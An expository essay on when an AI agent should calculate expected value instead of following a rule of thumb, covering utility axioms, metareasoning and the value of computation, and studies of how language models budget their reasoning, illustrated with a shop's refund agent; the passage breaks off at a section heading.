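# When an AI agent should calculate expected value instead of following a rule of thumb

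## Rules of thumb, expected value and the choice between them

An AI agent is a program that acts for someone, for example by sending messages, editing files or paying out money. At each step it has to choose an action. It can use a heuristic, a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information. Or it can calculate each action's expected value by listing the possible outcomes, multiplying the value of each by its probability and adding the results, and then take the action with the highest total. The theory of expected value goes back to Blaise Pascal and Daniel Bernoulli.

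Suppose a shop lets an AI support agent issue refunds, with a rule of thumb to refund anything under $50 and pass everything else to a member of staff. A customer writes that a $120 headset arrived broken, attaches a photograph, and asks for a refund. The agent passes the claim on because the headset cost more than $50. It doesn't need to judge the customer's honesty or consider the photograph.

Now let the same agent calculate. It writes down five numbers.

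| Quantity | Figure | Where the agent got it |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the headset | $120 | Order record |
| Cost of a staff review | $6 | Wage records |
| Chance that the claim is false | 10% | No source |
| Chance that the wait loses the customer | 4% | No source |
| Future profit from a customer who stays | $200 | No source |

An honest customer gets the $120 either way, so the comparison leaves out that payment. Paying at once loses the shop money only when the claim is false, for an average loss of 0.10 × $120 = $12. A review costs $6 plus 0.04 × $200, or $14, assuming it catches every false claim. The expected values are −$12 for paying and −$14 for handing the claim over, so the agent pays, whereas under the rule it handed the claim over.

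If the chance of a false claim is 12% instead of 10%, paying at once costs $14.40 and the answer changes. The agent had no evidence for 10% over 12%. Both would be invented numbers, meaning figures that rest on no measurement, record, cited source or tested model. Three of the agent's five figures are invented in this sense. A builder could find evidence for some of them. For example, the chance of losing the customer presumably depends on the length of the wait, and California is setting a target for that. From 1 January, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), businesses there must try to connect the customer with a person within 15 minutes or call the customer back.

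The general formula for an action $a$ is

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} p(o\mid a)\,u(o)$$

Here $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, and $p(o\mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $a$. This probability is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, which need not be based on a record of how often such things happen. The outcome's utility, $u(o)$, is a number for how much it matters to the decision maker. When the formula uses utilities, the sum is called expected utility. The refund calculation used dollars instead, which is harmless for small sums. For a shop that a single $12,000 loss could close, dollars would understate the harm, because that loss is much more than a hundred times as bad as losing $120.

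### What the utility axioms establish

It is not obvious that one should multiply and add. A cautious shop might look only at the worst case. The usual defence of the formula starts from preferences and works back to the numbers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the best-known version, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns gambles with stated odds and puts four conditions on how someone ranks them:

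- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person ranks one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same chance of the same third thing does not change which of them is better.

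Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the person always ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. Continuity makes it possible to measure the utilities. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday, we can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. We then find the chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, that the person would find exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok has utility 0.75. The end points are arbitrary (1 and 5 would put Bangkok at 4), so only the relative distances between utilities are meaningful.

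Refund claims do not come with stated odds. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) addresses such cases. Savage's axioms govern preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks acts as if by expected utility, and one can infer both the probability function and the utility function from those preferences.

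These are strong results about consistency, which has some practical value. Someone who would swap A for B, B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A ends up where they started with less money, and could do it again. But the theorems don't establish that the numbers are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as "a minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside which beliefs are reasonable. An agent could satisfy all the axioms while being certain that every customer is honest, or that every customer is lying. Good statistics aren't enough by themselves either, since a mountaineer with full weather records for a region still has to judge whether they apply to the day of the climb.

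A single choice also doesn't reveal the probabilities and losses behind it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), which tries to infer language models' values from their decisions on clinical cases, explains that the same choice can fit different losses under different probabilities. Handing over the headset claim fits a 12% chance of a $120 loss, but it fits equally well a 5% chance of a loss the shop counts as $300 because one successful fraud invites more. Savage's theorem avoids this problem only by assuming preferences over every possible pairing of consequences with states, including acts that nobody could perform.

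Philosophers also dispute the axioms. Maurice Allais gave the standard counterexample in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Those preferences violate independence, because the second choice is just the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. Joyce (2005), in the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, goes through the replies. One is that people are simply making a mistake. Another is that winning nothing feels worse after turning down a sure million, so the table misdescribes the outcomes. Joyce concludes that expected utility is still the best overall account of rational choice. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that theorems of this type cannot justify the theory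 at all, and that decision theory needs a firmer foundation.

Accepting all the axioms of expected utility theory does not by itself give someone a reason to calculate. On Joyce's account, the theory offers expected utility as a way to assess the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure to follow. Rational decision makers, Joyce writes, "merely act as if they maximize subjective expected utility". Savage himself used the axioms mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency", which can be done after a decision is made.

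### Standards and procedures

Moral philosophers had debated the same gap. Act utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would do more good, and its critics objected that nobody could live by it. Bales (1973) discusses their objections at length in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* ("What should one expect of act utilitarianism?"), an article in Polish. One objection is that someone who stops to compare the merits of rescuing a drowning man and not rescuing him has in effect chosen not to rescue him. A more serious one is that if every act must be weighed, the weighing must be weighed too. An agent choosing between A and B has a third option, C, which is to calculate, and a fourth, which is to think about whether C is worthwhile, and so on without end.

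J. J. C. Smart, who defended act utilitarianism, answered that act utilitarians can use rules of thumb, such as keeping promises, whenever time is short or further thought would gain too little. The critics replied that the utilitarian must still decide in each case whether to follow the rule or examine the case afresh, so the regress starts again.

In *Act-utilitarianism*, Eugene Bales (1971) distinguished accounts of what makes an act right from procedures for deciding what to do, and thought both sides had confused the two. A correct account of rightness may not provide a usable method for finding the right act, and a method's failure is not evidence against the account. Bales was discussing the actual rather than expected consequences of acts, but the distinction applies equally to expected value.

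A shop can adopt expected value as its standard and still forbid its agent to calculate it. If the shop receives 10,000 claims a year, its managers can use the accounts to estimate what a $50 limit costs and what a $150 limit would cost, counting fraud, staff time and lost customers, and choose the cheaper one. The agent then only compares a price with the limit. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) calls the moral version of this arrangement indirect utilitarianism, and *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker) argues that people who judge by consequences should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate.

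Bales's distinction between a standard of right action and a procedure for making decisions answers the objection that someone following the standard would stop to calculate while a man drowned. It gives less help to a builder, who still has to choose a procedure for the agent. Calculating expected value every time is one option, and it should be judged by its results, as a $50 limit should. Evidence is needed to compare the results of calculation with those of simple rules.

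### Small worlds and large worlds

An expected value calculation needs a list of what might happen. Savage's example of a good list is an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl either gives a six-egg omelet or ruins the other five eggs. Using the saucer means washing it whatever happens, and throwing the egg away may waste a good one. The list has three acts, two states (the egg is good or rotten) and six consequences, and nothing important is missing. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage doubles the number of states to cover both answers.

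This works as long as one can name the missing question. Savage contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", and took the first as the principle behind the theory. A person who followed it completely would choose one plan now for the rest of their life, covering every contingency. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous", and thought that nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. People instead confine their attention to a world small enough for the principle to work. Savage had no general criteria for choosing that small world, and suspected that the choice was "a matter of judgment and experience".

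Later writers call the other kind a large world. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) describes a small world as a situation whose structure is fully known, and a large world as one in which people do not know or anticipate everything that might be relevant.

The refund table is a small world with two states, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. Savage noted that one makes a world smaller by neglecting distinctions between states, and here the neglected distinctions could matter. The claim could be true because a courier dropped one box or because the whole batch is faulty. If the batch is faulty, the shop should stop selling the headset, and the $120 is a minor concern by comparison. An agent that calculates using only the table will assign both cases the same value, −$12.

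In *Radical Uncertainty*, John Kay and Mervyn King blame the failures of large economic models on treating large worlds as if they were small. Sam Savage (2020), in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, defended small models and his father, Leonard Savage. He agrees that it is naive to model a large world the way one models a small one, but he compares a small model to a paper airplane, which is a better starting point for building an airliner than a handsome plastic-block replica because it flies. He also cites William Perry, the former US defence secretary, who was asked whether he had ever built a mathematical model to solve a thorny problem at the Pentagon. Perry said there was never enough time or data, but that his mathematical training had made him think differently. Sam Savage recommends following Perry's example by understanding probability and knowing when not to build a model.

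That seems right for the refund desk, where cases from both kinds of world arrive in the same queue. A shop with thousands of past claims for broken headsets faces a decision close to Savage's egg example. A message that the headset caught fire while a child was wearing it doesn't belong in the table, whatever probability the agent assigns to it.

### Why language models sharpen the question

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the loop as follows. The agent starts with a goal $g$ in ordinary language. At each step $t$, it receives an observation $o_t$, such as the customer's message, along with the history $H_t$ of earlier steps. From these the model generates written reasoning $r_t$ and an action $a_t$, such as a call to the payment system. It can also rate its own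 uncertainty with numbers between 0 and 1 if instructed to. The agent calculates an expected value only if the model writes the calculation into its reasoning or the builder supplies separate software to do it.

A few lines of instruction can get a model to write out an expected value calculation. The prompts in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) direct a model to calculate the expected value of each choice from its own probability and the payoffs in the case, then pick the better choice. One worked example compares a fixed cost of 50 with a 20% chance of losing 300. The expected value of taking the risk is −60, so the model should pay the 50.

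When people did such analyses by hand, they had to list the outcomes themselves, and someone with no figure for false claims would see an empty cell in the spreadsheet. A language model can easily fill that cell, in prose that reads like the rest of the analysis. The weak point is the inputs rather than the arithmetic. Models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) made roughly rational decisions about contracts, given the chances of success they had reported. The evidence on the inputs is mixed, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) concludes from medical diagnosis tasks that the probabilities the strongest models state are imperfect but informative, and that users should test them before relying on them.

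The shop has three questions to answer before its agent pays anyone $120. Should the agent think further, for example by opening the customer's order history, when that takes time and may change nothing? Should it calculate expected value or just apply the $50 limit? If it does calculate, and gets expected values of −$12 and −$14 using three numbers it made up, should it act on the result?

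## Deciding whether more thinking is worth its cost

Before it pays, the refund agent has to decide whether to open the customer's order history. Deciding which reasoning to do next, and when to stop and act, is called metareasoning. Much of the theory dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s, when researchers were building medical and game-playing programs that would always have benefited from more time to compute.

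*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) gives the example of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress or respiratory failure. If she is in failure and nobody puts her on a ventilator, she could go into cardiac arrest. If she is put on one needlessly, weaning her off it may take a long time, and pneumonia could kill her during the prolonged hospital stay. She should go on the ventilator only if her probability of respiratory failure is above $p^*$, the break-even point at which the two choices are equally good. A computer can work out her probability from a large network of medical relationships, but the calculation takes time while she struggles to breathe.

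Suppose the program has run briefly and its estimate is above $p^*$. More computing will refine the estimate, but it can help the patient only if the new estimate might fall below $p^*$. Otherwise the doctors will do the same thing after a delay. Horvitz and colleagues subtract the harm of the delay from the expected improvement in the decision and call the result the expected value of computation. Once no further amount of computing has a positive value, the program should stop and give its advice. The statistician I. J. Good had drawn the underlying distinction in 1952 between Type I rationality, which follows the axioms of decision theory however much time and effort the reasoning takes, and Type II rationality, which takes that time and effort into account.

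### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea its general form in 1991. In the notation of De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, slightly rearranged, the value of a computation is

$$VOC(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b']\Big]-\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

Here $b$ is what the agent believes now, and $c$ is the computation it is considering, such as opening the order history or writing another paragraph of reasoning. Afterwards it will believe $b'$, which it can't know in advance, so $\mathbb{E}_{b'}$ averages over the possibilities, weighted by how likely $c$ is to lead to each. Each $a$ is an available action, and $U(a)$ is the utility of taking it. The first term is the average expected utility of the action that will look best after the computation, and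 the middle term is the expected utility of the action that looks best now. The cost has to be in the same units as the utilities.

If the same action comes out best under every possible $b'$, the first two terms are equal. The agent may learn that the action is somewhat better or worse than it thought, but if its beliefs are consistent, these changes average to zero. That leaves just the cost, so a computation has value only if it might change the agent's choice.

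This already rules out a lot of thinking. In the refund example, paying at once and handing over the claim cost the same when the chance of a false claim is 14/120, or about 11.7%. Opening the order history helps only if it could raise the agent's estimate from 10% to above 11.7%. Looking up the price again helps only if the first figure could be more than $20 too low.

### A reliable check and an invented one

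Suppose option A is worth 10 for certain. Option B is worth 14 with probability 0.4 and 4 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 4 = 8. An agent that must choose immediately takes A.

The agent can first run a check that always reveals what B is worth, but this reduces its return by 1. In 40% of cases the check shows that B is good, so the agent takes B and gets 14. In the other 60% it takes A and gets 10. The average return before subtracting 1 for the check is 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 10 = 11.6. Without the check the agent would get 10, so the value of the computation is 11.6 − 10 − 1 = 0.6, and the agent should run the check.

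Suppose the agent instead uses an invented check, which also uses up 1 but returns "B is good" 40% of the time regardless of the truth. When the agent then takes B, it gets only 8 on average, because the answer carried no information about B. Its average is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.2, or 8.2 after subtracting the 1 for the check.

| What the agent does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Takes A without checking | 10 |
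| Takes B without checking | 8 |
| Buys the reliable check and follows it | 10.6 |
| Buys the invented check and follows it | 8.2 |

The invented check leaves the agent 1.8 worse off than not thinking at all. Running the check accounts for 1 of that, and believing its answer accounts for the other 0.8. Yet an agent that thinks the check is reliable will calculate a gain of 0.6, the same as for the real check, because every term in the formula comes from the agent's own beliefs. A log of the answers wouldn't be enough to tell the two checks apart, since both favour B 40% of the time, so someone has to compare the answers with what B turned out to be worth.

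Most real checks lie between these extremes. Say a check gives the right answer with probability $q$, whether B is good or bad. Following it gains 4 whenever the agent rightly switches to B, and loses 6 whenever it wrongly does so. The average gain before the price is

$$0.4q\times 4-0.6(1-q)\times 6=5.2q-3.6$$

This exceeds the price of 1 only if $q$ is above about 0.88. If $q$ is below about 0.69, it is negative, and an agent that knew $q$ would ignore the answer and stay with A. A check that is right four times out of five gains 0.56 here, a little over half its price.

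A language model can easily produce a check whose $q$ is unknown. When instructed to verify the photograph of the headset, it can write a sensible paragraph concluding that the damage looks genuine, whether or not it can recognise a faked photograph.

### Why agents have to approximate

The formula values a computation as if the agent will act immediately afterwards. Usually the agent could keep thinking, so the real value of the first step includes what later steps could gain by building on it, minus their costs. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) explains that choosing the next test properly means considering every possible sequence of tests. There are 1,860,480 ordered ways to run five tests out of 20, not counting the different results each test could have. Working through them all would usually take far longer than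 the decision justifies.

The usual shortcut is to pretend that only one more computation will follow, use the formula as it stands, and stop when no single step has a positive value. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proved that whenever thinking is worthwhile under this one-step rule, it is also worthwhile under the best possible policy. But the rule can make an agent stop too early.

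In the A and B example, suppose each check is right only 65% of the time, costs 0.1, and makes errors independently of the others. One check that favours B raises the chance that B is good from 40% to about 55%. The agent needs 60% before B beats A, so a single check can't change its choice, and under the one-step rule it stops at once. But two checks in a row that favour B raise the chance to about 70%. Running one check, and a second only if the first favours B, gains about 0.24 on average and costs about 0.15, so the agent loses out by following the one-step rule.

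The same failure can matter much more. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) describes an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Failing to evacuate a city that is badly hit counts as 20 times as bad as evacuating one. One weather simulation may not give the manager enough confidence to leave people where they are, but two or more could.

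Hay and colleagues showed that under the best policy, the average number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information about B is worth 1.6 and each check costs 0.1, so the agent should average no more than 16 checks, however informative they are.

Callaway and colleagues used these two extremes to build a better approximation. If more computing never makes decisions worse on average, the benefit of the best course of thinking must lie between the one-step gain and the gain from perfect information. A program can calculate or estimate both with fairly little computing. To score a computation, it takes a weighted mix of these two gains and a third, the gain from perfect information about only the facts that the computation concerns, then subtracts a multiple of the computation's cost. The program finds the weights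 by trial and error on practice problems.

The learned policy was tested on problems small enough to solve exactly. In one, the program could run as many simulated trials as it chose before picking among two to five options, but each trial reduced its earnings. The learned policy earned 0.654 on average, compared with 0.660 for the exact best policy and 0.60 for the one-step rule. Always thinking for as long as possible earned 0.20. In a planning task, where each step opened up further choices, thinking for as long as possible produced a net loss.

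In these problems, though, the program starts with an exact model of how each computation will change its beliefs, which Callaway and colleagues list as a limitation. A language model has no exact model of how another thousand words of reasoning would affect its answer.

### Learning which strategy suits which problem

An agent also has to choose how to think, which may matter more than how long it thinks. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, studied how people choose between heuristics and slower methods. The value of using a strategy on a problem is the expected utility of the action it leads to, minus the value of the time the strategy takes. Fully comparing all the strategies would usually take longer than running the most accurate one, so people can't be choosing that way.

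Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn to predict each strategy's accuracy and running time from features they can see at a glance. For a gamble, these might be the number of options, how evenly the probabilities are spread and the range of the payoffs. People then use whichever strategy has the best predicted trade-off between the two. In earlier theories, people learn which strategy works best on average in some setting or for some type of problem. Using features lets people choose sensibly on a problem unlike any they have met before. Their account also fits the older finding that people under time pressure switch to quicker heuristics. Four new experiments by Lieder and Griffiths supported their account over its rivals.

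The refund agent could learn in the same way. It might use visible features such as the price, the age of the account and whether there is a photograph to choose between applying the $50 limit, reading the order history first, and calculating expected value. Calculating wouldn't necessarily be the most accurate strategy, since a heuristic relies on fewer estimates that could be wrong.

The difficulty is that a psychologist's subjects find out whether they were right, while the shop learns that a claim was false only if somebody investigates it. When the agent pays a fraudulent claim at once, the shop records a satisfied customer, so a system that learns from those records will overestimate the value of paying at once. To correct for that, the shop would have to investigate a random sample of paid claims.

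### Deciding how to decide also costs

The regress that critics raised against act utilitarianism applies here too, because estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. In practice, even the first estimate can be a problem. Horvitz and colleagues warned of "significant overhead" when a program evaluates its own reasoning as it goes, and Callaway and colleagues write that metareasoning often takes more computation than its benefits justify.

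One reply is that a builder can work out a policy for thinking before the agent starts, by analysis or by training, so that the agent needs very little computation to apply it. In the tornado problem, the manager has 24 hours, and each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned policy picks the next simulation in one to three milliseconds. Callaway and colleagues counted each choice as taking about a thousand times that long, and the policy still produced better evacuations than dividing the simulations evenly between the cities. Metareasoning is worthwhile here because a mistake about what to compute wastes hours. It would make less sense for an agent whose next thought costs a tenth of a cent.

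Another reply is that the estimate can be rough. Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, studied programs that decide which measurements to take before acting, and found that cruder estimates of a measurement's value saved a lot of computing with little loss in the quality of the results. A builder can go further and replace the estimate with a fixed test, such as having the refund agent open the order history whenever the price is over $50 and the account is less than a month old. The agent doesn't evaluate the test when using it, so the regress stops.

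The most thorough reply is to judge the agent's whole program instead of each decision to think. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian called this standard bounded optimality in 1995. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, describes it as relating an agent's behaviour to its architecture and environment. The builder asks which of the programs the machine could run would do best in its environment, once the time spent thinking counts against it. That program doesn't need to justify each thought, and it may not do any metareasoning if the machine would do better without it. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a similar standard in research on human thinking, which assesses a way of thinking by how well it balances the quality of decisions against the resources used to make them.

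This moves the regress to the builder, who also has limited time to search for a good program, but the builder searches once and the shop receives 10,000 claims a year. A more serious worry is that the environment changes. A policy that worked on last year's claims may be wrong for a new kind of fraud, and an agent that never reconsiders its policy won't notice, so somebody has to keep testing it.

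### Teaching language models when to think

Language models made the problem practical again, because they charge for thinking by the token (a word or piece of a word). De Sabbata and colleagues turned the value of a computation into a training reward for a model's written reasoning:

$$R=\log\pi(y\mid z,x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\, l(z)$$

The question is $x$, the correct answer is $y$, and the written reasoning is $z$. The probability the model gives to the answer, with or without the reasoning in front of it, is $\pi$. The reasoning is $l(z)$ tokens long, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty per token. If the reasoning raises the model's probability for the correct answer from 20% to 80%, its score is log 4, or about 1.4, minus the penalty for its length. If the model would have answered correctly anyway, the reasoning adds almost nothing to the score, and the penalty is still subtracted.

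De Sabbata and colleagues trained two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on questions in science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. For each question, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning. They kept those that scored above the average for that question, trained the model on them, and repeated this for five rounds. The trained models wrote 35–42% fewer tokens than the same models did when prompted with worked examples. They also wrote 23–32% fewer than models trained only on whether their reasoning reached the right answer, with accuracy as good or slightly better. The savings were largest on easy questions, so the models had learned something about when to think, as well as to write less.

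An agent that takes hundreds of actions must also decide how often to plan. A common design has the model reason before every action. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) weighs how much a new plan would improve on the old one against the drawbacks of replanning. Replanning uses tokens and delays the next action. Less obviously, it can make the agent's behavior unstable, since an agent that keeps changing its plan may never finish one.

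In the first experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model planned on a fixed schedule, either at every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on, or never. It played Crafter, a survival game like Minecraft, and searched for a route through a network while seeing only the part nearby. In both tasks it did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. Planning at every step used the most computation and gave worse results, and in the route-finding task the agent that always planned doubled back the most. Because extra planning made decisions worse here, a builder can't assume that an agent with spare tokens should use them.

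When asked to "plan only when necessary", the model tended to plan always or never. Training did work, but only in two stages. Paglieri and colleagues first had an 8-billion-parameter model imitate games in which a larger model planned at varying intervals, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a penalty for each token of planning. Without the imitation stage, the agent that could choose when to plan did worse than one that never planned. With both stages, the small model slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter model (0.387 against 0.379) while writing 85% fewer tokens. The large model had not practised the game, so much of the small model's advantage may come from training in general.

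### A separate controller for long tasks

During a long task, an agent might try a new approach, repair an old one, check a result, or stop. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta-Reasoning Agent in which a separate controller makes this choice. In each four-stage cycle, the controller updates a short written account of progress, proposes several next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and sends the chosen work to "workers", which are other calls to the same model. The controller's own calls use the same budget as the workers' calls.

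Dahal and colleagues compared the Meta-Reasoning Agent with an agent that had the same workers but chose each action in a single call, given the whole history. The budget was 100 model calls per problem, or 1,200 on ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild a program by reading its documentation and running the original. The scores below are percentages, with the single-call agent's first and the Meta-Reasoning Agent's second.

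| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini (long chains of reasoning) | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding programs) | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

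The controller did better in all 12 comparisons, though several of the differences are small. At smaller budgets it could do worse. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 400 calls on ProgramBench, it scored 56.6% against 62.7% because it used calls that the workers needed, the same overhead problem as in 1989.

The reason the controller helps is less clear. Part of the gain may come from doing more work, since the single-call agent often stopped early. With GPT-5.5, it used only about 18% of its budget on ProgramBench. But extra work probably isn't the whole explanation, because with Claude Opus 4.8 the single-call agent doubled its calls as its budget grew and improved by less than three points. The controller also judged finished work more accurately than the workers did. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' stated confidence ranked the correct proof higher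 55% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 88% for the controller's verdict.

The controller is instructed to judge which step is worth the resources it uses, and it answers in words rather than calculating the value of a computation. More checking does not always help. The Meta-Reasoning Agent did worse than the simpler agent on chess problems, and a first look at the records suggested that it had abandoned correct answers after reconsidering them.

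### Sharing a budget between problems

An agent with a queue of claims has to divide its thinking between them, and should think harder about a $2,000 claim than a $60 one. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used exams to test how models divide their thinking. Each exam gave a model 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions at once, with the points for each question and a single token budget for the whole exam. The model could answer in any order, skip questions and come back to them.

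The seven models mostly worked through the questions in order. The effort they spent on a question had little relation to its points, with a correlation of 0.00 for 5 questions, 0.04 for 10 and 0.11 for 20. With 20 questions, the correlation between effort and position in the list was −0.48, so later questions got much less effort. In one set of exams, about a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with a large token budget for that question alone. An agent that overestimates its chance of solving a problem will also overestimate the value of continuing to work on it.

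Telling the models to plan their budget spread their effort over more questions but didn't direct more of it to the valuable ones. On 20-question exams, all seven models would have done better, by 5 points on average, if each question had received an equal share of the tokens regardless of its point value or difficulty. A builder can impose this rule of thumb with one line of code and give expensive claims a larger share with another.

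Five of those models were fairly small, and the other two were versions of DeepSeek-V4. Stronger models have trouble too. In *R^3-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave sets of six problems to models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They compared each result with the best division of the budget in hindsight, based on how often the same model had solved each problem alone. The hindsight division scored higher in 71 of 72 comparisons. No agent could match that standard, because it wouldn't have those success rates. But with a moderately tight budget and no tools, even an equal split beat three of the six models in the main results. When budgets were very tight, models most often missed solvable problems because they had used the whole budget on others. With looser budgets, they more often stopped after partial progress.

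### Whether the thinking rests on evidence

All of this work addresses how much an agent should think, and much less whether its thinking is based on anything true. The benchmarks have answer keys, so a worthless check lowers the score, and the reward that De Sabbata and colleagues used needs the correct answer to calculate the gain. An agent at a refund desk has no answer key, so it could use exactly the right number of tokens and still use them all on checks it made up.

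Zhang argues for asking which evidence a computation needs, as well as how much to compute. An agent might start on a customer's headset claim after the first message, only for the customer to write back that it was a different headset. Deleting the mistake from the agent's notes may not be enough, because a summary written in the meantime may also include it. Zhang suggests recording what each piece of work depends on, so that the agent can discard the work that relied on the mistake. This is a research proposal, with no measurements yet.

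*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the decision to think more follows the evidence. A learner predicts labels that mostly follow a simple rule, but a few don't fit it. These could be noise, a quirk of one input, or a sign that the true rule is more complicated. The learner can consider more complicated rules in exchange for a penalty, and the best choice can be calculated exactly. In one case, the evidence gave a 71% chance that the true rule was more complicated, but that alone did not justify more thinking. The best choice was to consider such rules if the penalty was small, and to note the exception and carry on if it was large.

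Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were bad at deciding whether extra thinking was worthwhile. When they were given only the history and the penalties for thinking, they made the same decision every time, even where their own predictions had begun to shift towards the more complicated rule. When the prompt stated how much the extra thinking would gain, the three models that Li and colleagues allowed to reason at length weighed the gain correctly against the penalty. Without that figure, only one of the three finished its reasoning, and it failed to estimate the gain. Much smaller networks trained on the task learned roughly when extra thinking was worthwhile.

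If larger models share the weakness, the shop should measure how useful the order history is rather than ask its agent to guess. The shop can review a few hundred old claims, count how often the history changed the decision and how often that change was right, and put both figures in the agent's instructions.

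## Choosing between a rule and a calculation

A rule of thumb saves time, but simple rules also sometimes predict better than methods that use more information, even when the extra information and computing take no time or effort. Psychologists call this a less-is-more effect. It means that an agent with plenty of time and tokens shouldn't always calculate. But in some experiments, language models lost points because they didn't weigh the odds and payoffs available to them.

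### Why a rule that estimates nothing can win

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain less-is-more effects by splitting the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{total error}=(\text{bias})^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

A method's predictions can depend on which sample of past cases it is given. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of the method's predictions across many samples of the same size. Variance measures how much the predictions differ from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A rule with nothing to estimate has no variance, because it gives the same answer whatever the sample.

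Suppose the shop has investigated thousands of refund claims and found 10% of them false. The true rate for headsets is 8%, but nobody knows this. The agent can use 10% for every product, or it can estimate a separate rate from the 20 headset claims that the shop has investigated. Using 10% gives a bias of 2 percentage points and almost no variance, so its squared error is 0.02² = 0.0004. The separate estimate has no bias, since it would average 8% across many samples, but its variance is 0.08 × 0.92 / 20, or about 0.0037, which makes its squared error about nine times as large. The shop would need more than 184 headset claims for the separate estimate to be better.

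This can change the decision. With the costs in the original refund table, the agent should pay a claim for a $120 headset immediately if the chance that it is false is below 11.7%. Using 10% as the estimate always gives the right answer here. But a sample of 20 claims has about a 21% chance of containing three or more false ones. The estimate would then be at least 15%, and the agent would hand over claims it should have paid.

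However, the estimate with the smaller squared error can still lead to worse choices. If the true headset rate were 14%, the 10% figure would still have a smaller squared error than the noisy estimate (0.0016 against 0.0060), but it would lead to the wrong choice every time. The noisy estimate would lead to the right one slightly more than half the time. A rule's bias is harmless only while its estimate is on the same side of the break-even probability as the true rate.

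Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials of different degrees to samples of 30 days. Polynomials of higher degree can bend more times, so they fitted the samples more closely, but those of degree 4 best predicted the temperatures on other days. Gigerenzer and Brighton then invented a location whose true temperature curve had degree 3. A degree-2 curve predicted better there than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true shape, because the degree-10 curve also fitted the noise.

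### Equal weights and single reasons

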